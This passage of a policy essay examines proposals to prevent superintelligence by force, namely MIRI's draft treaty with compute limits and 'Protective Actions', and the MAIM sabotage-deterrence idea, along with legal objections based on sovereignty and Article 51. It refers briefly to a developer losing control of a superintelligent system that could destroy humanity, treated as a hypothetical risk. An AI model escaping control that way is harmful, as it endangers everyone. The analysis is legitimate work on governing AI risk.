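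Their argument from self-interest works only on governments that find the evidence convincing. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to calls for a treaty, argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, for instance by helping scientists design a universal vaccine. A government that agreed could reject the ban in good faith. The coalition would then be threatening a country over a scientific disagreement, and the threat would be justified only if the coalition were right about the danger.

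### The draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI published a full draft of the agreement it wants. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. The agreement's main rule limits the number of computing operations a developer may use to train an AI model. Anyone could train freely with up to 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and inspectors would monitor the work. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal. For models that already exist, the ban on further training would begin at 10²³.

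These limits are strict by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models using more than 10²⁵. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another of that size.

The coalition would enforce the limits by controlling chips. Members would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility open to inspectors. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them would need at least a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Cheating with a small cluster would therefore be very slow. Intelligence agencies and police would search for hidden chips. If inspectors suspected a site in a member state, its government would have to let them in within 24 hours.

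The draft also restricts research, because better methods need less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁴-operation model with fewer than 10²² operations after a little over four years, and would no longer need approval. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the operations needed to match existing models might fall by a factor of 60 each year, which would shorten the four years to little more than one. A holdout that continued its research could therefore make the coalition's limits obsolete without building a large cluster.

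MIRI kept the main elements of the draft in its *Summary* (2026), and the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. Some politicians now support a ban. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would prohibit superintelligence domestically and require the government to push for an international ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation with similar aims, according to Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti, who runs the pro-ban group ControlAI, mentions no provision in either proposal for using force against a country that refuses.

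The US government, which would have to lead the coalition, is moving in the other direction. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* recounts that when a reporter asked President Trump that month whether the AI industry should slow down, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins". Vice President Vance told companies to stop if they were building Frankenstein, but he also called their requests for regulation a Trojan horse. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

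### Article XII, clause by clause

Article XII governs Protective Actions, the draft's term for sabotage, seizure or strikes against a project to build superintelligence. A member may take one without prior approval if it has "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working to build or deploy superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or imminently intends to. The target does not have to be a member.

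The draft does not define credible evidence, but Article II makes the target's aim easy to establish. Under that article, unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose. This would include a government secretly training a weather-forecasting model large enough to exceed the limits.

Protective Actions are a last resort. Before taking one, a member should try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may skip them in an emergency or if time is short. The article sets no minimum period for these steps, and a member that appeals to the Council need not wait for its consent. MIRI's 2026 summary describes a stricter duty to exhaust the alternatives first, but the draft requires only that a member try some other approach before using force.

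A member may then sabotage the project through its computers, intercept or seize chips, or destroy hardware and disable the buildings that support it. The action must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which puts the mission ahead of protecting civilians. The attacker may not use the threat as a pretext for taking territory or changing the government. The article prohibits permanent occupation but does not mention temporary occupation.

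The attacker also has to publish a statement that explains its purpose, identifies the activities and equipment it is targeting, and promises to stop once the target meets conditions it lists. It may delay the statement until security permits. That exception could nullify the requirement for covert sabotage, since a government that has planted harmful code may want to keep it secret for years.

An action must end as soon as the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, someone verifies that the chips have been surrendered or destroyed, or the attacker decides that the threat has receded. Other members promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or respond to it with reprisals or sanctions. The coalition's Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. If it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose extra monitoring on the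 attacker, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend a Protective Action against it.

### A hidden cluster in a non-member state

Suppose a country that has refused to join the coalition is hiding 10,000 H100 chips in a disused mine. The chips would cost about $310 million at the price Scher and colleagues give. At half their maximum speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days. A coalition member sees new power lines and cooling equipment in satellite images, and a smuggler tells its intelligence service about the chips. The country's government says the site is a medical research centre and refuses to admit inspectors.

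The member must judge whether the evidence is credible. Cooling equipment would look much the same at an ordinary data centre, and the smuggler may be lying for money. Even if the chips are there, the member must judge what they are for. The presumption in Article II applies to development that breaks the limits, and owning chips is not the same as training a model on them. But Article XII also refers to breaches of the rule that chips must be in declared facilities, so a government eager to act could treat the hidden cluster as enough proof.

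The member cannot tell whether it has time to try sanctions, because nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would take. The country could pass the legal limit in two days, so the member might declare an emergency and skip sanctions altogether. But passing the limit would not in itself endanger anyone, since companies have already trained far larger models.

A member that decides to act could cut the power or bomb the mine. Cutting the power would probably kill fewer people, but the same lines may supply a town. The requirement of proportionality gives little guidance on the choice, because almost any limited attack looks proportionate to the extinction of humanity. The requirement would restrain the member only if it also accounted for how likely extinction was, and the article does not mention probability.

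After a raid, the member cannot easily tell whether it has succeeded, because some chips may have survived underground and only people inside the mine could check. If the target's government still refuses inspectors, the member can declare the threat over or bomb again. The target has never promised not to retaliate, so it may fire missiles at the member's own data centres. Until the Council's review, the member can make all these judgements alone.

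### States that never joined

The country with the mine can reply that, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. The coalition can promise its own members that it will attack clusters like this one, but it cannot oblige the country to accept the attack. A rule can bind non-members if states generally come to accept it as law, but a new agreement that some states openly reject would be far from having that acceptance.

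The members also cannot make an exception to the UN Charter by agreement among themselves, because under Article 103 a state's duties under the Charter override its duties under other treaties. Article XII therefore relies on the Charter's exception for self-defence, on the grounds that the scale and speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive" action. This reading of the law is contested when applied to an AI project that has attacked nobody.

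The precedents do not settle whether a ban may lawfully be enforced against states that refuse it. Scher and colleagues cite the UN Charter's enforcement provisions, which only the Security Council can use, and UN sanctions on Iran, which the Council authorised. They also cite two attacks it did not authorise: the Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy Iranian centrifuges, and the June 2025 air strikes on Iran. These show that states sometimes attack nuclear programmes, but not that they have a right to. When Yudkowsky offered Israel's attack on Osirak as a precedent for his proposal, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of his TIME article replied that no treaty had authorised the strike and that it was unlawful, though he thought Israel had been right. He knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-member that has not first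 attacked a member.

Other parts of the agreement avoid this weakness. Members can stop selling chips to a non-member, and refuse to buy its AI services, without its permission. The legal claim against former members is also stronger, because they accepted the terms for leaving when they joined. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the draft on the book's website, requires a state that leaves to give a year's notice, surrender or disable its large clusters, and remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. These terms give states another reason not to join.

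MIRI hopes to make the problem rare. Its paper *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025) proposes giving members access to the coalition's computers for safe uses and helping poorer countries pay for monitoring. Outsiders would face trade restrictions and a shortage of chips. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits. If China, the United States and their close allies all belonged, a holdout could not easily replace chips as they wore out. The plan is convincing for most countries, but a government that stockpiled chips before the agreement could still build a cluster like the one in the mine.

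### Who would police the United States and China?

The Executive Council, which reviews Protective Actions, would at first have only two members, the United States and China. It could make decisions only if both agreed, and the voting rules don't require either to abstain when its own conduct is at issue. If American aircraft bombed the mine by mistake, the Council could find against the United States only with American consent. Inspections of suspected sites also need the Council's agreement, so each country could block an inspection on its own soil.

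A state in MIRI's coalition can use force without permission, and a veto stops only the condemnation, whereas a veto in the UN Security Council stops the Council from authorising force. Smaller members would be equally free to act but would have no veto to protect them afterwards. If one of them struck a laboratory in a rival's territory, the two great powers could punish it, even though either of them could do the same and veto the condemnation.

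The version on the book's website would have spread power more widely. Its council had 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and decided most matters by majority vote, so the others could outvote the United States or China. Scher and colleagues say the change reflects who leads in AI and helps the agreement adapt quickly, and they would let the Council expand later. The smaller council is probably more acceptable to the United States and China, and no ban can work without them, but it removes the most plausible check on either country.

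The remaining safeguard is the two powers' suspicion of each other. Each would run its own intelligence effort against the other and receive everything the coalition's inspectors found. If one cheated, the other could take a Protective Action. This is in effect a threat of sabotage, much like the one at the centre of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a separate proposal for rivals who have no treaty. The threat may be enough to keep the two powers honest with each other, but it would not protect a third country if they agreed to misuse the article together.

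### Why MIRI puts the threat in writing

Many treaties do not specify what will happen to a state that defies them. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could also leave this out, but they want to state the consequences because a clear threat deters better than a vague one. A government that expects superintelligence to make it rich will not fear the technology, so it needs a reason to fear the response. Yudkowsky and Soares add that plain warnings reduce the risk of war through miscalculation.

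A written rule also lets the drafters set limits on attacks. Scher and colleagues assume that governments that fear for their survival will act regardless of the law, and concede that no agreement can prevent this. Article XII would at least require the attacker to explain itself, stop at a stated point and face a review. This is a good argument if the attacks would happen anyway. If some would not, the article may cause them by giving a nervous government a legal justification and a promise that other members will not punish it.

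Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a report on catastrophic AI risk for the US government, agrees that the United States should have tools to enforce a future deal, though he thinks a treaty is hopeless because the US Senate would have to ratify it. When asked about preparing bombs for rogue data centres, he told Liron Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that "certain things don't have to be said". Leaving the threat unsaid would avoid publicly humiliating the country concerned, which might make it easier for its leaders to back down, but it would also leave them unsure what they must do to be safe.

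MIRI's writings differ on how much a threat can achieve. Scher and colleagues call deterrence core to the agreement's effectiveness. In *The Coalition* (2025), however, MIRI compares the agreement to wartime alliances such as the one between Britain and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. It argues that deterrence cannot prevent superintelligence because some powerful actors want it too much to be deterred, so the coalition would have to defeat them by making the work impossible. Deterrence can work on some governments and fail on others, but if it fails on even one well-armed holdout that already has enough chips, the coalition may have to carry out the strike.

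## The case for deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

A government can threaten to sabotage a dangerous AI project without a coalition or treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers will threaten one another this way to protect their own survival, and that the threats could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name imitates Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower dared to launch nuclear weapons because the other could still destroy it in return.

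### From spying to strikes

Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American company is about to hand its research over to thousands of AI systems, which will design their own successors with little human help. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this an intelligence recursion. It could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close. The United States might then build unmatched weapons, perhaps including some that could disable China's nuclear forces. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that no American promise of peaceful use would reassure a rival. If the company lost control of its AI, the system might destroy China along with everyone else. China's leaders would therefore have a reason to stop the recursion whether or not they expected the Americans to stay in control.

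Rival states would probably start by spying on the AI company, as they may do already. They could then covertly sabotage its software or equipment, attack its computers openly, and finally strike its data centres or the power stations that supply them. If this failed, they could attack targets that have nothing to do with AI. Strategists call this an escalation ladder. Each step shows that the attacker is serious and gives the other government a chance to back down before the next.

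A government that expects its rivals to sabotage a recursion has less reason to start one. It may prefer to slow down, admit inspectors and negotiate limits that bind both sides. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can check one another's AI work well enough for a more stable arrangement.

MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state that practises MAIM acts before its rival has superintelligence. This is prevention, although Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that MAIM lacks much of what made nuclear deterrence reliable, such as certainty about who attacked and confidence that the victim could hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because sabotage can disrupt a project whoever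 carries it out. They are right about the damage, but the victim of an anonymous attack cannot know which activity provoked it or how to avoid the next one. The early steps of the escalation ladder would therefore have to be more open than saboteurs usually prefer.

### Whose survival?

A state that follows the logic of MAIM acts to save itself, unlike Bostrom's coalition, which would act for humanity. Both would want to stop a project whose makers might lose control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even a country's allies would fear such a project.

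In other cases the two motives lead to different actions. If an American superintelligence posed no risk of human extinction but gave Washington power over Beijing, China would still have a reason to sabotage it. If both countries instead raced carelessly and stayed level, the danger to humanity could be greater than ever, but neither would have much cause to fear domination. The main remaining reason for sabotage would be the fear of an accident, and both governments have shown they can tolerate that risk.

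A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that stealing a rival's AI model is arguably a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. The theft may well make the thief safer from domination, but if the model is dangerous, two governments now have it instead of one.

Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Hendrycks and his co-authors also want the United States to stay competitive in AI. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, an earlier critique of MAIM that Mazarr wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that a state may treat it as an act of war. Their claim resembles Bostrom's view that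 reckless development is aggression, and it faces the same legal difficulty, because nobody has carried out an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change once governments understand the stakes, and remark that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

### A forecast and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will stop one another from seizing a monopoly on superintelligence, and says the world was already approaching that condition when it was written. It also recommends that governments make this stand-off last by building data centres far from cities, agreeing on what would provoke sabotage, and not fortifying their projects in ways that would alarm a rival. Someone could accept the forecast and still think the stand-off is too dangerous to encourage.

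A reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's forum post about the paper, complained that the authors presented what they wanted to happen as inevitable. Publishing such a forecast can make it more likely to come true. If American officials read that China is bound to attack their data centres, they may start preparing their own attacks.

Oscar Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates how likely the forecast is to come true if the United States leads in AI. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent.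 These are one person's guesses, and a commenter on his article reached about 60 per cent for low-level sabotage and 17 per cent for the extreme kind. Delaney's figure also covers any slowdown of six months or more, so the chance of a stand-off that lasts for years must be lower.

There is little public evidence for the forecast so far. Mazarr, writing after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, finds that neither government seems to be thinking in these terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not see China approaching a profound disadvantage. Covert sabotage might already be under way, but secret attacks would not amount to the open understanding that the recommendation requires.

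Even if the forecast is correct, people can disagree about whether the stand-off is desirable. Delaney compares three outcomes: sabotage that escalates to nuclear war, a long slowdown that the United States and China negotiate, and an American race to superintelligence that China does nothing to stop. People have reason to accept some risk of war to get a long pause if they think nobody can make superintelligence safe without one, but not if they think engineers have nearly worked out how to make it safe.

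### Drawing a red line

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence, which draw partly on Mazarr's work. The rival must know which action will provoke a response, and must be unable to reach its goal without taking that action. The threatening state must be able to detect the action, and must have both the means and the will to respond. The harm from the response must outweigh what the rival stands to gain, and the rival's leaders must care about that harm. The list omits the condition that a government that holds back must expect others to leave it alone.

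Hendrycks proposes the intelligence recursion as the red line that would trigger sabotage. Abecassis thinks this is dangerously late, because a decisive weapon may follow soon after a recursion. The line is also unclear. If AI does 40 per cent of a laboratory's research one month and 43 per cent the next, that step would not justify an attack, and neither would any later step. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem. Moving the line earlier creates a different problem. A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually also better at AI research, so a rival that attacked over such an improvement would be attacking the normal work of the software industry.

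Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how severe the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Talks between governments, or a mild act of sabotage, could also make the limits clearer over time.

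Ambiguity is less of a problem when everybody can see what has happened, as both governments would if the American power grid collapsed. But the automation of research takes place inside a company, and the two sides could honestly disagree about how far it had gone. Hendrycks and Khoja say that precise lines are unnecessary. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection that a rival cannot recognise this one. Abecassis would rather draw the line at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can count. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that better inspections could support earlier lines of this sort. The drawback is that states would have to give up some useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

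### Knowing what a rival is doing

Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but chips and data centres may be poor measures of progress in AI. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an article for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025 after spending much less than its American competitors, thanks partly to better algorithms, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. A breakthrough might also happen too quickly for anyone to understand the intelligence about it in time. AI development is spread across many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States, and Arnold expects Chinese laboratories to be harder to penetrate than American ones.

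Spying creates its own risks. A spy who can tell how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as theft. The rival may also spread false information to look less advanced than it is.

The United States could make two mistakes that could be disastrous. It could miss a rival's real bid for superintelligence and lose everything that MAIM is supposed to protect, or it could misread a stock of chips meant for a national cloud service as such a bid and attack a project that threatened nobody. Arnold fears that each government would also worry about the other's mistakes and strike early to avoid becoming the victim of one.

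False alarms could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose intelligence agencies examine 100 large AI projects, two of which are real bids for dominance. If the agencies recognise 90 per cent of real bids and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other projects, they will raise an average of 1.8 true alarms and 4.9 false ones, so nearly three in four alarms will be false. The figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever real bids are rare.

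Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, which weakens the case of critics who compare MAIM with a calm world that may not be possible. But publicly threatening to sabotage a rival that crosses a red line puts a government under pressure to act when its spies report a crossing, even if it could otherwise have waited for better evidence.

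Their remedy is transparency, such as inspections and devices that verify where chips are. Abecassis finds the plan circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to win inspections but may need those inspections to know when to carry out the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ordinary espionage, which is possible because security at most laboratories is lax, and add inspections later. This avoids the circularity while security stays lax. But a government that took MAIM seriously would soon want to tighten security, so Arnold's objection remains the most serious one, at least until two rivals agree to inspections that work.

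### Damage that lasts

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy to disrupt. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and powerful states could block the supply of new chips for months or years. Abecassis agrees that sabotage would slow a project down but doubts that it would stop one. Developers watch a model closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if they find that someone has interfered. They can also spread their hardware over many sites. Even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly.

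How effective sabotage must be depends on what the rival hopes to gain. Let *s* be the chance that a bid for superintelligence succeeds if nobody interferes, and *d* the chance that sabotage stops it for good. Let *G* be the value of success to the government and *C* the cost of trying. A government that goes by expected value will make the bid if

*s*(1 − *d*)*G* > *C*.

If *s* is one half and success is worth 100 times the cost, the bid is worth making until *d* reaches 98 per cent. Abecassis allows that cautious leaders might give up sooner. But threatening sabotage that would only delay the project does little to raise *d*. To deter a determined government, rivals would also have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets outside AI. If the government expected to suffer harm worth another 24 times the cost, whether or not its bid succeeded, a *d* of 50 per cent would be enough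 to deter it. Abecassis points out that such threats are also much more likely to escalate.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that a government loses its project whether it halts the work or a rival wrecks it, so it may as well continue and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A threatened rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it fortified its laboratories and refused to negotiate, other states would know its intentions and could consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps".

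The reply supports a weaker proposal, using sabotage to delay reckless projects. Delay is worthwhile if governments use the time to reach an agreement or make AI safer. But slowing a project does not deter it, and the next steps against a fortified laboratory would presumably include the kind of war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Iran's attacks in 2026 gave the first clear evidence of what happens when commercial data centres are bombed. On 1 March, the day after the war began, Shahed 136 drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes a devastating fire, power cuts, and further damage as firefighters fought the flames. A drone also damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, perhaps only by landing nearby.

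People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the Amazon sites there were still not working normally on 11 March. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that Amazon advised customers to back up their data and move their work to other regions. It also reports that US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

The attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that AI hardware is physically vulnerable, since a few drones disrupted services across a country. *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that large data centres are hard to hide and extremely expensive to protect against physical attack.

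Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites do not show whether MAIM would work, because there was no bid for dominance to deter. Iran was already fighting the United States when it hit the commercial sites, which were in two other countries, and it had not warned Amazon to stop a dangerous project. No public evidence links the sites to superintelligence or to military operations, though Iranian state television said the aim was to identify the sites' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. Amazon's advice to move work elsewhere fits Abecassis's expectation that a developer could carry on at other sites.

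One of Wildeford and Delaney's objections was that governments regard AI training as legitimate and missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. Yet both sides reportedly bombed data centres within the first week of this war. The taboo may therefore be weak in wartime, though a peacetime attack on American soil by another nuclear power would be far graver.

### Would a government carry out the threat?

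Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would take that step. In 2018, the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Delaney adds that the United States might be unable to tell whether a Chinese long-range missile carried a nuclear warhead, so even a conventional strike on a data centre could look like the start of a nuclear war. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also warns that the first country to reach superintelligence might be able to prevent such an attack altogether.

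Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state can build credibility step by step. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, so the milder measures need no bold political decision. A government that has carried out some sabotage will find it easier to convince others that it would do more. One commenter on Delaney's review gave a 95 per cent chance that China would use the milder measures and only about a 20 per cent chance that it would resort to direct strikes.

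If those guesses are roughly right, a rival would believe only the least damaging threats. Covert sabotage is credible but would probably cause only delay. An attack on data centres across the United States could do far more, but few leaders would order it while the danger was still uncertain. Escalating in stages helps show resolve but gives the rival time to repair and protect its equipment. The critics' case is therefore strong against the more severe attacks but much weaker against covert sabotage.

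### What restraint would earn

A threat gives a government no reason to hold back if it expects sabotage anyway. Suppose the United States stops short of a recursion, but Chinese hackers keep damaging its AI companies because they cannot be sure it has stopped. The United States would have held back without avoiding sabotage. It would also need to know that China was holding back. Delaney expects a furious American response if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, but he thinks a China alarmed enough to use sabotage would probably accept limits on itself as well.

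Superintelligence would make promises between states hard to enforce. The United States could pledge never to use its AI to overthrow the Chinese government, but once it had overwhelming power, no outside pressure could hold it to that pledge. Delaney considers building the pledge into the AI itself, so that the system would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but suspects that the United States would not want to bind itself so firmly.

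Hendrycks and Khoja rely on verification to provide this assurance. They think rivals would prefer mutual visibility to an all-out race, and that the threat of sabotage would give them a reason to accept visibility. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure that the leading country would agree, because MAIM would lock in the present balance of power. The United States might instead protect its data centres, conceal its progress and promise massive retaliation.

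Under Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would watch each other closely, keep up in AI research, and protect their infrastructure so well that neither would need to fear a sudden defeat. He argues that Cold War stability came from each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate, whereas MAIM would require both to stand ready to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on Cold War experience and proposes making American AI more resilient.

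The disagreement depends largely on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, uneven across fields, that would give neither country a moment of total superiority. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could create such a moment within months or years. If Mazarr is right, there may never be a bid for superiority worth attacking, though he concedes that a single decisive threshold could make a strike tempting again.

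His approach also deals better with a rival that wants to dominate than with one that is careless. Strong defences might persuade China that an American AI could not conquer it, and a promise not to attack would calm a nervous government. But the promise would also rule out attacking a laboratory that was about to lose control of its system. Once it lost control, other states would have only their defences against the superintelligence.

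## The sovereignty objection

Bostrom's coalition, MIRI's agreement and MAIM would all let some governments decide what another country may build. The people of that country did not choose those governments and cannot remove them. Defenders of sovereignty argue that this is wrong even when the danger is real and the motive is sincere, because no state has the authority to make itself the guardian of others.

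A guardian normally gets the role from someone else, such as a court, which can also take it away. A state that bombs a foreign laboratory to save humanity has given itself the role, and it judges its own evidence. If a man with a deadly infectious disease refuses to stay at home, a health authority may quarantine him after a doctor has examined him, but his neighbours may not lock him up because they think he looks ill. The neighbours would have a much better case if the town had no health authority, or if the man sat on its board and could block its decisions. Supporters of unilateral action think the world is in roughly that position.

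### What sovereignty protects

Sovereignty allows a people to govern itself, which includes deciding what risks to accept for what benefits. A poor country may reasonably accept more danger than a rich one from a technology that could cure its most common diseases. This argument is strong for most technologies but weak for superintelligence, because an elected government can accept a risk for its own citizens, but nobody has authorised it to accept a risk of extinction for foreigners. A defender of sovereignty can answer that a state that attacks to stop the project also imposes a risk on foreigners, since a raid that might start a nuclear war endangers billions of people who never agreed to it. The principle of self-government alone therefore does not settle whether the state building superintelligence or the state threatening to attack it should back down.

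The equality of states is a better basis for the objection. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed dozens of sailors, and the Royal Navy later cleared the mines without Albania's consent. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held Albania responsible for the explosions but also held that the minesweeping had violated Albania's sovereignty. The judges rejected Britain's claimed right of intervention, partly because only the most powerful states could use it.

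A right to protect humanity by force would also favor powerful states. If an American laboratory were about to cause an existential catastrophe, everyone in Nigeria would be at risk of dying too, but Nigeria could not bomb the laboratory to prevent it. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), written in response to that year's war with Iran, argues that making war a legal option again would benefit at most the few governments that can fight far from home. Ukraine, Taiwan and many smaller states rely on the rest of the world to insist on the ban.

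The ban also restrains war because it is fairly clear. Other governments can usually see whether one country has bombed another and decide whom to condemn or help, but they cannot see whether a distant danger was grave enough to justify the bombing. Defenders of sovereignty accept that a clear rule will sometimes forbid an attack that would have saved lives. When obeying the rule might lead to extinction, they also need to show that a looser rule would be just as dangerous, most plausibly because it would make war between nuclear powers more likely.

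### What a breach costs

Many of the people harmed by a breach of sovereignty had no part in the policy that provoked it. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* cites an estimate that at least 1,205 civilians died in the early stages of the 2026 attacks on Iran. Many Iranians clearly had little say over the country's nuclear programme, since their government had massacred thousands of protesters that January.

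Other governments can also copy the justification. The United States argued in 2026 that it needed no new legal basis for attacking Iran, because the two countries were already in an armed conflict. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* (2026) points out that Russia was already in a conflict with Ukraine when it invaded in 2022, and nobody thinks that made the invasion lawful. Likewise, if the United States may bomb a Chinese data centre because superintelligence threatens everyone, China may bomb an American one for the same reason.

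A breach can also destroy trust in agreements. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had said the safeguards there were working satisfactorily. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) called the raid a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. According to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025), the strikes on Iran in June 2025 cut off inspectors' access, and the IAEA could no longer account for about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

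An agreement on AI would require governments to declare their large computer clusters. If other members may bomb clusters, the declaration is also a list of targets, so a nervous government has a reason to leave some out. A supporter of force could reply that governments would hide more clusters if they did not fear attack. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether a government that cooperates can expect not to be attacked.

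### The *Caroline* and three readings of Article 51

Lawyers usually trace the right to strike first to an incident in December 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States at night, seized the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying rebels in Canada, and set it on fire. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later told the British envoy, Henry Fox, that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was instant and overwhelming, leaving "no choice of means" and no time to deliberate. Britain also had to show that it had used no more force than self-defence required.

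Webster was trying to restrain a powerful state that had acted inside a country with which it was at peace. A state that attacks a foreign AI project would usually be in the same position. Grotius's older standard was similarly strict. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*](#), quotes his view that defensive war is justified only when the danger is immediate and certain, "not when it is merely assumed".

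Lawyers read Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves an "inherent" right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", in three ways.

| Reading | When a state may use force | Legal standing | Would it cover a foreign AI project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an attack | Once an armed attack has begun | Everyone accepts this much | No |
| Before an imminent attack | When an attack is about to happen and nothing else can stop it | Many states and scholars accept it, but others do not | Only if someone is about to attack with the AI |
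| Before a distant attack | When a danger may become an attack later | Few lawyers accept it | Perhaps, if building the AI counted as preparing an attack |

The strict reading takes the condition in Article 51 literally. Supporters of the middle reading rely on the word "inherent". According to a statement quoted in the legal journal JUSTICE, the Charter left the existing customary right untouched, including the right to act against an imminent attack. The third reading makes the condition almost meaningless, since nearly any armed rival might attack one day.

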